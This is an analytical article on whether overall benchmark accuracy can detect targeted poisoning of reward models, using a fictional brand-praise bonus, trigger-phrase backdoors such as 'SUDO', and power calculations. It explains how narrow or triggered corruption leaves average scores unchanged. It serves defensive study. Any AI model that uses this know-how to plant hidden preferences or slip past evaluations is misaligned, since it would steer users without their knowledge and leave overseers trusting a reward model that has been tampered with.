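# The statistical power of overall preference accuracy to detect targeted corruption of a reward model

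## Reward models, preference accuracy and statistical power

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people, or another AI system, preferred one answer to the other. They then use its scores to train a language model or to choose among that model's outputs. An attacker who can add examples to the preference data can therefore influence the language model without modifying it directly.

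Developers usually check a reward model by its overall accuracy, which is the share of benchmark items for which it gives the preferred answer the highest score. The power of that check is the probability that it detects a real difference of a stated size. Power is high when corruption degrades the reward model everywhere, but it may be barely higher than the false alarm rate when the corruption affects only answers about a single brand.

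### From preferences to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique used to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, relies on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, because few people could write down a formula for a good answer. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. Labellers see a prompt with two answers and choose one, and each comparison is recorded as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Developers take a copy of a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it to predict the labellers' choices. The labeller need not be human. In a common variant, the subject of *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a language model produces N answers and a trusted judge marks the best as chosen. The rejected answer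 is then either the worst of the remaining answers or a random one of them.

The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the first to the second. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes training a reward model as logistic regression on score differences. It makes sense to test the model by checking whether it orders unseen pairs correctly and what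 happens when somebody uses it.

Training minimises log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. At a gap of +2 this loss is 0.13; at −2 it is 2.13, and the pair's effect on the model's parameters is about seven times as strong. This is useful with honest data because training concentrates on the pairs the model ranks wrongly. But if somebody has planted pairs that contradict the rest of the dataset, the model tends to score the rejected answer higher in those pairs at first, so each one affects the parameters more than an honest pair that the model already ranks correctly.

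A trained reward model has two main uses, which *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares. In reinforcement learning, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model is not updated. It produces N answers, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest.

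### Accuracy on one item and over a benchmark

A benchmark item is a prompt with one answer known to be better and at least one known to be worse. The reward model scores each answer separately, and the item counts as a win if the better answer scores highest and as a loss otherwise. A margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5. Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench pairs one good answer with one bad one, so random scoring wins half the time. RewardBench 2 mostly sets one correct answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the random baseline to 25 per cent.

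Overall accuracy is the share of wins, though benchmarks differ in how they average. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains and averages the six domain scores equally. An item in its instruction-following domain (160 prompts) therefore affects the overall score about three times as much as an item in the domain for staying on topic (495 prompts).

There is decent evidence that overall preference accuracy measures something useful. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual recall, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and task performance. The relation was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, while some with high scores gave poor results because they were built on a different base model from the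 one being trained. They concluded that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

That correlation is between two averages, however, which limits what it can show about tampering. None of the tasks measured model outputs about a particular company. The result supports using accuracy to measure general competence, which a careful attacker leaves intact.

### A planted preference for one brand

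Suppose a company trains a reward model that ranks 90 per cent of benchmark items correctly. This is strong but realistic, since the 2024 leader on RewardBench scored 89.0. A supplier of some of the preference data has added pairs in which the chosen answer praises Brellis, a fictional kettle maker, and the rejected answer is at least as good but doesn't mention Brellis. After training, the reward model adds a bonus to any answer that praises Brellis, but ranks other answers much as an honestly trained model would.

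Security researchers call this poisoning and classify it by what the attacker wants to break. The attacker may want to ruin the reward model altogether, for instance by swapping chosen and rejected answers throughout the dataset. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls such indiscriminate attacks "availability poisoning" and notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal them, because accuracy falls sharply. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, concludes that a customer who validates the model before accepting it would reject it. Malik and colleagues flipped preferences in one of their training sets to produce bad reward models as controls, and those models did score low.

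The Brellis attack instead corrupts a natural group of inputs. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced this kind of attack for ordinary classifiers in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker wants errors on one subpopulation and unchanged performance on the rest, and they measure the two separately, as target damage and collateral damage. The attacker can add training examples but cannot see the victim's parameters or actual training data. A contractor who sells preference data is in roughly that position. Nobody has to tamper with the inputs after training either, since real customers will ask about kettles anyway.

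In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the fault appears only when the input contains a trigger. The reward model might favour Brellis only when the prompt contains the phrase "harbour lights", and treat kettles fairly otherwise. Under Jagielski and colleagues' definition, such an attacker wants to leave the model's behaviour unchanged on the entire natural distribution of data. A benchmark of natural prompts therefore contains only inputs on which the attacker is trying to change nothing.

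Targeted corruption is a change to a reward model, made through its training data, that alters the model's preferences only on inputs the attacker chose. Group and trigger attacks are both forms of targeted corruption.

### What optimisation does to a narrow fault

A fault in a reward model can matter even if it is too small to noticeably change the benchmark score. It might not matter if the model only graded essays, but developers optimise against the model, and optimisation favours whatever scores highest, including answers that a benchmark would rarely contain.

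Best-of-N sampling can make a rare behaviour much more frequent. Suppose the language model praises Brellis in 2 per cent of its answers to questions about kitchen equipment, and the planted bonus outweighs any other difference between answers. With 16 independent samples, the chance that at least one contains the praise, and therefore that the user receives it, is 1 − 0.98^16, or 28 per cent. With 64 samples it is 73 per cent. Reinforcement learning can increase the frequency further, because each update makes praise more common in the next round of answers.

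Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the general effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a "gold" reward model stand in for true human preference, trained smaller proxies to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold score peaked and a gap opened between it and the proxy score. A penalty on drifting too far from the starting model, which is a common safeguard, did not measurably improve the gold score for a given amount of drift. More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best achievable gain in gold reward rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that term by only about 40 per cent.

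The faults in these experiments were accidental, caused by limited data or noisy labels. A planted fault has a consistent direction, which should make it easier for optimisation to exploit, though neither experiment tested this. However, optimisation can only amplify what the language model sometimes produces. If the model praised Brellis once in a million answers, best-of-16 would almost never find the praise, and reinforcement learning would have little to reinforce. The seriousness of a narrow fault therefore depends on how often the language model produces the targeted output, which the benchmark score doesn't measure.

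### Standard error, power and the minimum detectable drop

A coin is the simplest case for showing how small a change a test can detect. Suppose the coin is either fair or lands heads 55 per cent of the time, and someone flips it 100 times to find out which.

A fair coin flipped 100 times gives 50 heads on average, but the count varies from run to run. The standard error measures this variation. For a proportion p over n flips, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5 percentage points in this case. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every benchmark score, treating the benchmark's questions as a sample from a far larger pool. A different sample would have given the same model a somewhat different score.

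By convention, the test flags a coin as biased when the number of heads is at least 1.96 standard errors from the expected value, which here means 60 or more, or 40 or fewer. It flags a fair coin in about 6 per cent of runs, which is the false-alarm rate. The rate can't be exactly 5 per cent because the number of heads is always whole. The test flags the biased coin in about 18 per cent of runs, which is its power against a 5-point bias.

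There is no alarm in 82% of runs with the biased coin and 94% of runs with the fair one, so the absence of an alarm tells us very little about which coin was used. An alarm would also mislead, because 60 heads suggests a bias of at least 10 points, twice the real one. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn about this exaggeration in language-processing research, where they found underpowered comparisons to be common.

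With 1,000 flips, the standard error falls to 1.6 percentage points, the alarm goes off at 531 heads, and the power to detect the same biased coin rises to 89 per cent.

One can also fix the power and calculate the smallest bias the test would detect. With the usual 80 per cent power and 5 per cent false-alarm rate, this is about 2.8 standard errors, or 14 points for 100 flips and 4.4 points for 1,000. Miller calls it the minimum detectable effect, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likens it to the resolution of an instrument. Card and colleagues give a matching example in which 65 per cent of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A survey of 100 people detects the preference more than 80 per cent of the time, but a survey of 25 does so only about 30 per cent of the time. For a reward model that may have got worse, the equivalent is the minimum detectable drop, the smallest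 fall in accuracy that a test detects with 80 per cent power at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

If a reward model's true accuracy is 90 per cent, its measured accuracy on 1,000 independent, equally weighted benchmark items has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so it could easily score 89 or 91 per cent. Two versions of a reward model tested on the same items share part of this sampling error. Comparing their results item by item can remove the shared part, but not the differences that appear when a developer trains the same model twice on the same clean data.

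## Three views of what an unchanged accuracy score shows

In the Brellis example, the company retrains its reward model with the supplier's data, and the model scores 90 per cent on the company's benchmark, the same as before. People who build reward models would tend to take this as good news, since a damaged model usually scores worse (the screening view). Researchers who study poisoning would reply that a competent attacker keeps the score unchanged, so the result is weak evidence about whether an attack took place (the blind-spot view). People who study evaluation methods would first ask how large a fall the company could have detected. They think the weakness lies mostly in how developers compare scores, and that better statistics would fix much of it (the measurement view).

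Only the poisoning researchers considered an attacker. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to help developers choose a reward model, while Miller and Card and colleagues studied how to tell whether one model is really better than another. The screening and measurement views apply this evidence to targeted corruption, which these researchers did not study.

### Overall accuracy as a screen

The most direct evidence for the screening view comes from control models that Malik and colleagues trained on about 270,000 comparisons with the preference labels flipped. At one learning rate, the model trained on the original labels scored 60.0 on RewardBench 2, and the model trained on the flipped labels scored 6.1. Guessing would score about 25, so the second model had learned to prefer wrong answers. At two other learning rates, flipping the labels lowered the score by about 35 and 14 points.

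The models with low scores also performed poorly in use. When the model that scored 6.1 chose the best of 16 answers, the average task score was 20.8, compared with 53.6 for its honest counterpart. Reinforcement learning against it lowered a language model's score from 54.1 to 38.0, whereas comparable honest reward models raised it to about 60. The flipped model that still scored 42.0 did much less harm, and the language model trained against it finished at 56.4. The paper doesn't give the share of pairs that the researchers flipped, so we can't tell how small an indiscriminate attack the benchmark would still detect.

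The 0.87 correlation with best-of-16 performance extends the point to models that mostly had nothing deliberately wrong with them. Some of the detail helps the screening view too. Scores in the mathematics domain were especially good at predicting results on mathematics and coding tasks, so a developer can sometimes trace a weakness to a particular skill. The verdict also doesn't depend much on the choice of benchmark. Across 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench and at least 0.89 with three other measures. (Of course, benchmarks that agree this closely may also share their gaps.)

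A defender of the screen can also argue that narrow corruption is hard to keep narrow. Because a reward model is a single network, data that trains it to favour praise of Brellis may also train it to favour advertising in general, which would make it misjudge items on factual accuracy or staying on topic. Poisoning experiments have found some effects outside the target group. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked large image classifiers, the error rate outside that group rose by an average of 1.3 points in one dataset and 2.9 in another. On film reviews, it rose by half a point for one model and fell slightly for the other. The film reviews are probably the better guide because reward models also read text, and they give this argument only modest support.

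The caveat that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient matters most in reinforcement learning. In runs by Malik and colleagues, two reward models scored 72.9 and 71.9 but had a mismatched base model, and they left the language model at 54.5 and 55.8, barely above its starting point. A reward model that scored 49.8 but had a matching base raised it to 60.2.

The screening view is therefore easiest to defend as a rule for rejecting models. A developer should throw out a reward model that does badly, and can find out quickly, since the benchmark takes about eight minutes for a model with eight billion parameters. A pass indicates that the model isn't broken in general. Proponents of the other two views dispute how much it indicates about kettles.

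### Why a targeted attack might leave no trace

Jagielski and colleagues give exact definitions of target damage and collateral damage. The attacker picks a filter F, which is a rule that returns 1 for inputs in the target group and 0 for all others, and a set of examples to plant. Let f be the model that training produces without the planted examples and f′ the model that it produces with them. For a fresh input x with correct label y,

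$$\text{target damage}=P(f'(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1)-P(f(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1)$$

$$\text{collateral damage}=P(f'(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=0)-P(f(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=0)$$

In the Brellis case, F selects comparisons in which one answer praises Brellis. The reward model makes an error when it prefers that answer even though the other is better.

The blind-spot view follows almost directly from the attacker's aim of keeping the second quantity near zero. The company should expect an unchanged score whether the supplier is honest or is dishonest and competent. Since an unchanged score is about equally likely in both cases, it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about which is true.

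Jagielski and colleagues showed that such attacks work on real classifiers. Their simplest method takes examples that resemble the target group, gives them a wrong label and adds them to the training data. With 126 planted images in a training set of 25,000, they raised one group's error rate to 74 per cent. Their film review experiment is closer to the reward model case, because the classifier was a language model with an added final layer. With two planted reviews for every honest one in the target group, the five worst-hit groups lost 30 points of accuracy on average, and one lost 51. The error rate elsewhere rose by at most one point. These are the worst results among the groups they tried, whereas an attacker such as a kettle maker has a fixed target and can't choose the product that is easiest to corrupt.

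They also prove that some learners can't resist the attack at all. One such learner takes training data that falls into k separate groups and uses a majority vote of the labels within each group. The attacker finds the smallest group, which holds at most n/k of the n training examples, and adds a copy of each of its examples with the label reversed. The learner then has equal evidence for the right and wrong labels in that group, and nothing in the data indicates which copies are genuine, so it can only guess. The attack needs even fewer planted examples when one group is much smaller than the rest. With 1,000 training examples and a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, 20 planted examples are enough with a probability above 99 per cent.

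This is a strong result, but it concerns a simple kind of learner that a reward model only loosely resembles. The proof assumes that groups don't overlap and that the learner knows which group each input belongs to. But a question about kettles is also about kitchen equipment and shopping, and honest comparisons on those subjects may make the model's scoring of kettles fairer.

The proof also requires the learner's predictions for a group to depend only on that group's labels. Nearest-neighbour methods and some linear models behave this way. For neural networks it is a conjecture with some experimental support, but Jagielski and colleagues point out that their own results are evidence against the strict version, because no group fell to zero accuracy even with two planted examples for every genuine one. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) define a looser condition that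 only requires predictions for one input to resemble predictions for the rest of its group. They expect learners that nearly meet the strict condition to be vulnerable as well, but their theorem covers only the strict case.

The theorem's most important restriction here is that it covers only automatic defences. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse and carefully annotated validation set might expose an attack, provided that whoever builds it knows which groups an attacker might choose. A benchmark could be such a set. The theorem is about whether a learner can resist corruption, and it leaves open whether a test score would reveal the corruption afterwards. The blind-spot view therefore needs the further premise that the benchmark contains few or no items from the target group.

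The company could instead filter the training data, but Jagielski and colleagues tried several methods with mixed results. One method, TRIM, repeatedly discards the examples with the highest loss and retrains. Planted pairs start out with a high loss, so TRIM can remove them at first. But once the model favours the wrong label for a group, that group's honest examples have the high loss, and TRIM discards those instead. In tests on photographs of faces, TRIM cut the damage to one group from 31 points to 6 but increased the damage to another from 24 to 26.

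### Why some groups are easier to corrupt

Since the supplier can only target kettles, it matters whether they are an easy target. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) attacked about 15,000 groups in artificial data and census records. They used only linear classifiers and recorded how many planted examples it took to make the model misclassify half of a group. Neither a group's size nor the model's original accuracy on it predicted that number well.

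A good predictor of how easily a group could be corrupted was the extra loss, over the whole clean dataset, of a model that gets the group wrong. If some model can misclassify the group while classifying nearly everything else correctly, the clean data does little to counteract the attack. If the group is surrounded by other data that the model classifies confidently, the attacker has to overcome that data too. This is a problem for the screening view, because the groups that are easiest to corrupt are those whose corruption least affects overall performance, so attacks on them should tend to be harder to notice. Rose and colleagues didn't test this, but it seems to follow from what they measured.

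Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments, mostly on neural networks, and reached a different conclusion about size. They flipped labels in groups that are meaningful to people, such as non-toxic internet comments that mention Buddhism. With two flipped labels for every unflipped one, accuracy on that group of 314 comments fell by 2 points in the smallest language model and by 82 in a medium-sized one. Averaged over groups, the damage was between 22 and 89 per cent greater in the largest models than in the smallest, depending on the dataset. But accuracy on the smallest groups fell little in any model. The average drop was 4 points for the comments and 9 for a set of celebrity photographs, and the researchers concluded that attacks on groups this small appear infeasible.

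The two findings on size may be compatible. Rose and colleagues counted planted examples as a share of the whole dataset and used an optimised attack, whereas Gupta and colleagues scaled the attack to the size of the group and flipped labels at random. The resistance of tiny groups is reassuring for anyone who relies on a benchmark, because a group too small to appear in the benchmark might also be too small to corrupt. It's unclear how far to trust this, because neither study trained a reward model and the networks in the comment experiments were far smaller than the language models that developers now turn into reward models. The trend with model size suggests that those larger models would be easier to corrupt.

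### Better comparisons as a remedy

People who hold the measurement view think developers often can't tell whether a score has changed. Card and colleagues made this case for the standard language-understanding tests of 2020. For each test, they estimated the smallest detectable gain over the best existing model. That gain was 1.62 points on a paraphrase test with 1,725 items, but papers claiming a new record on the test reported an average gain of 0.63 points. On a sentiment test with 1,821 items, the figures were 1.02 and 0.57. RewardBench 2 is about the same size as these tests, with 1,865 prompts. Card and colleagues also estimated that only 46 per cent of the published comparisons in their sample had adequate power, and most of the papers they drew on reported no significance test.

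Miller uses two fictional models and three tests to show how raw scores can mislead. One model leads on two tests, so a reader who counts wins would choose it. A proper analysis shows that both leads are within the noise and that the only reliable difference favours the other model. Error bars can also mislead if the test items aren't independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one from the usual formula.

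The main proposed remedy is a paired comparison, which tests two models item by item on the same benchmark. Suppose the company still has its old reward model and runs both versions on the same 1,000 items. If it compares only the totals, and accuracy is around 90 per cent, the score has to fall by about 2.6 points to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If it compares item by item, only the items on which the models disagree count. Say they disagree on six items and the new one gets all six wrong. If each model were equally likely to be right when they disagree, a split that lopsided, in either direction, would occur once in 32 times, which is below the 5 per cent threshold. The company would have detected a fall of 0.6 points. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items, uses this logic.

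Published practice doesn't seem to have caught up. Malik and colleagues (2025) rank reward models to one decimal place and give no error bars in their score tables, although some adjacent models differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. For the models they trained themselves, they list the best result over several settings and seeds rather than a typical one. There are signs of change in other areas. The 2026 monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, on AI systems that write software, devotes its first chapter to run-to-run variance, power and paired comparison. These two sources can't establish what most developers do, and companies may run checks that they never publish.

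A serious objection to the measurement view is that the statistics Miller recommends describe average performance over the whole pool of possible questions, and the attacker didn't choose kettles at random. If kettles are rare in the pool, a larger benchmark gives a more precise estimate of a number that hardly depends on them. A defender of this view can answer that the company should draw its items from a pool of kettle questions. That would work, but the company has to suspect kettles first, which is the same condition that Jagielski and colleagues attach to their validation set.

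### Where the views part

Hardly anyone would dispute that a reward model trained on thoroughly reversed labels will fail the benchmark, or that one with a backdoor will pass if the trigger phrase never appears in the benchmark and the backdoor has no side effects. The disagreement is about the cases between these extremes, and four things would settle most of it.

The most basic difference between the views is the size of the shift they predict in average accuracy. The screening view holds only if a harmful corruption visibly moves the overall score, either through the target items or by leaking into others. The blind-spot view predicts a shift close to zero. Jagielski and colleagues say that their attacks have a modest impact on overall accuracy. The size of that impact depends on how much weight the target items carry.

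The measurement view depends as much as the screening view does on coverage, the number of benchmark items that involve the target. No statistical method can find a change in preferences that the benchmark never tests. For example, when Jagielski and colleagues divided their data into 400 groups instead of 100, some groups had no members in the test set.

If some items involve the target, the sample size determines whether a test can distinguish their effect from chance. The measurement view is most useful here, because a developer can add items or switch to a paired comparison. The developer can calculate how many items are needed and judge whether that number is practical.

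Retraining noise could undo that gain. The example with six lost items assumed that the old and new models agree on everything the attacker didn't target, but two training runs don't produce identical models even without an attack. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models that share a base model, training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and the scores within each pair differ by about a point. If retraining alone changes the winner on dozens of items, in both directions, six losses caused by an attacker will be hard to detect.

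## How far a shift in a small slice moves the overall score

Suppose the company tests its reward model on 2,985 equally weighted items, the number in the original RewardBench. In ten of them, exactly one of the two answers praises Brellis. These ten items are the slice, the benchmark items on which the corruption can change which answer wins. The slice share, q, is the slice's weight in the overall score, here 10/2,985 or about 0.34 per cent. The slice drop, d, is the fall in accuracy within the slice.

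Overall accuracy A is a weighted average of accuracy inside and outside the slice:

$$A = q\,A_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{out}}$$

If the corruption changes nothing outside the slice, the second term is the same before and after, and subtracting one score from the other leaves

$$A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}} = q \times d$$

If accuracy on the ten Brellis comparisons falls from 90 to 10 per cent, the model gets one right instead of nine. Losing eight items out of 2,985 lowers the overall score by 0.27 percentage points, so a model that scored 90.00 per cent now scores 89.73.

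The formula also limits the drop in the overall score to 0.30 points, however strong the planted preference is. The model previously got nine items in the slice right, so it can't lose more than nine. Unequal item weights would change q but not the formula.

### A bonus for one feature

An 80-point slice drop is near the top of what is possible. A planted preference will often cause a much smaller one, because the answer with the favoured feature is sometimes the better answer anyway. To see how much this matters, write the corrupted reward as the old reward plus a bonus b:

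$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,f(x,y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and f(x, y) is 1 if the answer praises Brellis and 0 if it doesn't. Let m be the old margin, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The item is a win if m is positive. The bonus's effect on the margin depends on which answer praises Brellis.

| Answer with the feature | New margin | Effect on the item |
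|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | m | None, because the bonus cancels |
| Preferred answer only | m + b | A loss becomes a win if m was above −b |
| Rejected answer only | m − b | A win becomes a loss if m was below b |

Accuracy can therefore fall only on items where the rejected answer alone has the feature and the old margin was smaller than the bonus. An item where both answers praise Brellis is outside the slice, even though it is about Brellis.

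*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether style misleads reward models, includes an example of this. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy with one wrong word. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. The extra length added 0.19, much more than the original 0.01 margin, so the wrong answer now scored higher than the correct one.

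Now take ten Brellis items, five with the praise in the preferred answer and five with it in the rejected answer. The honest model wins nine. Its one loss, with a margin of −0.7, is on an item with the praise in the preferred answer. On the five items with the praise in the rejected answer, its margins are 0.4, 1.1, 1.9, 2.6 and 3.8. A bonus of 2 for the praise turns three of these five wins into losses, but it turns the original loss into a win. The model now wins seven items instead of nine, so d is 0.2.

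Even an unlimited bonus for the praise only lowers slice accuracy from 90 to 50 per cent, because the model gets all five items with the praise in the rejected answer wrong and all five with it in the preferred answer right. So d is 0.4, not 0.8, and the overall score falls by four items, or 0.13 points.

More generally, let a be the old accuracy in the slice and s the share of the slice in which the rejected answer has the feature. An unlimited bonus leaves slice accuracy at 1 − s, so

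$$d = a + s - 1$$

When a = 0.9, d is 0.9 if the feature is always in the rejected answer and zero if it is in the rejected answer 10% of the time. If it is there less than 10% of the time, the corruption improves the score.

The benchmark's format affects s. With three wrong answers to one right one, as in most of RewardBench 2, a feature unrelated to quality is three times as likely to appear in a wrong answer as in the right one. If only one of the four answers has it, an unlimited bonus for the feature leaves slice accuracy at 25 per cent, and d is 0.65. In both formats, slice accuracy falls to the level of random guessing.

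Many features are related to quality, or at least to what annotators choose. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted several of them in 2,500 examples from the training data of widely used reward models. When only one answer used a list format, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. On a benchmark with the same proportions, an unlimited bonus would give a d of about 0.25 for lists and 0.36 for jargon. For praise of a brand, s depends largely on how the benchmark's builders made their bad answers. If many of the bad answers read like advertising, s is high and the benchmark is more sensitive to this attack.

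### Style preferences as a natural example

RM-Bench comes close to testing these cases directly, though it tests for a preference for elaborate style rather than a planted preference. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues produced a good and a bad answer in each of three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. *AdaJudge* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, describes the scoring as comparing each good answer with each bad one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of these, the good answer is more elaborate in three, and the bad answer is more elaborate in three.

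The top-ranked model in Liu and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, won 74.7 per cent of the comparisons in which both answers had the same style. It won 89.0 per cent when the good answer was more elaborate and 46.6 per cent when the bad answer was. Suppose that without a style preference it would have won 74.7 per cent throughout. The preference then adds 14 points on a third of the benchmark and removes 28 points on another third. The loss is larger because the model was already winning most comparisons, so there were fewer losses to reverse. The affected slice is two-thirds of the benchmark and its accuracy drops by an average of 6.9 points, so the overall score falls by only 4.6 points, to 70.1 per cent. This is a rough illustration, since the three styles also differ somewhat in content.

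Two other models in the same ranking had almost the same overall score, despite opposite preferences about elaborate answers. BTRM Qwen2 7B scored 64.9 and SOLAR 10.7B scored 64.8. When the bad answer was more elaborate, BTRM Qwen2 7B preferred the good answer in 34.5 per cent of comparisons and SOLAR 10.7B did so in 69.4 per cent. When the good answer was more elaborate, the figures were 90.7 and 57.5 per cent.

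Removing a preference can be just as hard to see in the average score. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra examples in which an answer with an exaggerated feature, such as needless jargon, was ranked below a better one. On test pairs that differed mainly in one such feature, the average gap between how often the models picked the exaggerated answer and how often people did fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average RewardBench scores stayed essentially the same.

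The additive bonus is a simplification. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) similarly split the margin into a core part that reflects quality and a spurious part from features that only correlate with people's choices. The split is exact for the models they analyse mathematically, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. In a large neural network, the bonus for praising Brellis could vary from one prompt to the next, in which case a single b is at best an average.

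### Why a trigger has to change the ranking

In a backdoor attack, the change in reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer. The crudest version would be a reward model that adds five points to every answer whenever the prompt contains "harbour lights". Such an addition cancels, as does any term c(x) that depends on the prompt alone:

$$[r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

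*Poolwise* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the training loss, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking of answers within that prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that reward functions that differ only in this way also have the same optimal language model, so an attacker would gain nothing from a trigger that raised every score equally.

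A useful trigger has to change how the answers rank. In the bonus model, this means paying the bonus only when the trigger is present:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,t(x)\,f(x,y)$$

where t(x) is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. An item is now in the slice only if its prompt contains "harbour lights" and exactly one of its answers praises Brellis. If no benchmark prompt contains the phrase, q is zero, and so is the fall in the overall score, whatever the size of d.

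In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a trigger meant to reverse the reward model's ranking. They took comparisons between a more and a less harmful answer, added the word "SUDO" to some of the prompts, and swapped the labels on those pairs. At the highest poisoning rate, accuracy on prompts with the trigger was 27 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for an unpoisoned model.

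The two figures add up to 100, as they would after a complete reversal, which turns every win into a loss and every loss into a win. Slice accuracy then goes from a to 1 − a, so the drop, d, is 2a − 1. For a model that starts at 90 per cent, d is 0.8, the same as in the ten-item example. A trigger that reverses every ranking lowers slice accuracy by twice as much as an unlimited bonus for a feature that is equally common on both sides.

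### What accuracy discards

Because accuracy ignores the size of the margin, a large change in the scores can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose only the rejected answer praises Brellis and the honest model's margin is 6. A bonus of 5 for that praise reduces the margin to 1, so the item is still a win, but the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers the better answer falls from 99.8 to 73 per cent. If every margin in the slice were above 5, this bonus would flip no items and d would be zero.

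Benchmark pairs may well have larger margins than the comparisons that matter in use. Liu and colleagues point out that many benchmark builders save money by taking the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. In best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, the candidates all come from the same language model and are probably closer in quality. A bonus too small to flip a benchmark item could then decide many choices during training.

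The size of the bonus also matters in itself during reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when reward variance is low, meaning that the reward model gives similar scores to the answers a language model is likely to produce. A language model can therefore improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one.

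Razin and colleagues didn't consider attacks, but a planted bonus adds to the variance. If the language model praises Brellis in a share p of its answers, independently of the answers' other merits, a bonus of b adds p(1 − p)b² to the variance. With p at 2 per cent, a bonus of 5 adds 0.49 and a bonus of 10 adds 1.96, before any rescaling of the scores. If a bonus of 5 outweighs every margin in the slice, the two corrupted models have the same benchmark accuracy, but the larger bonus trains the language model more strongly to praise Brellis. Best-of-N sampling, however, uses only the ranking, so once the bonus outweighs all other differences between the candidates, making it larger has no further effect.

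A developer could look at margins instead. Rando and Tramèr thought accuracy didn't fully capture the strength of their attack, so they compared each pair's margin with and without the trigger. In the unpoisoned models, the two margins were positively correlated. As the researchers poisoned more of the data, the correlation became negative, and the pairs with the widest margins without the trigger tended to be those the model ranked wrongly by the widest margins with it.

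Moya and colleagues use the mean square of the spurious part of the margin, so gains and losses can't cancel. In the bonus model, the spurious part is b or −b on items in the slice and zero elsewhere, so its mean square is qb². This grows with the bonus and is the same whichever answer has the feature. As a check for tampering, the measure is limited because it is still proportional to q, which makes it zero on a benchmark with no relevant items, and because computing it requires knowing which feature is spurious.

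### When the average does move

The overall score falls noticeably if the target is broad. Jagielski and colleagues mostly divided their data into 100 groups and attacked one at a time, and they warn that with too few groups the effect on overall accuracy may be noticeable. If the groups are equal in size and the attacked group loses 60 points, overall accuracy falls by 0.6 points with 100 groups and by 6 points with ten.

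An attack on safety judgements in general would have a broad target. *SAFER* (2025) describes one that flips the labels on 0.5 to 5 per cent of the preference pairs, chosen using safety-related features inside the reward model. The attack substantially lowered accuracy on safety comparisons. If safety were one of six equally weighted domains, a 12-point drop in safety accuracy would lower the overall score by 2 points, but a developer who checked each domain's score would see the full 12.

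The average can also move because the damage spreads to inputs that the attacker didn't choose. If accuracy outside the slice falls by c, the full formula is

$$A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}} = q\,d + (1-q)\,c$$

When the slice is small, c has almost its full weight, so a slight spillover onto other items can move the overall score more than a very large drop within the slice. In the ten-item example, a fall of 0.27 points on the other 2,975 items would double the effect on the overall score.

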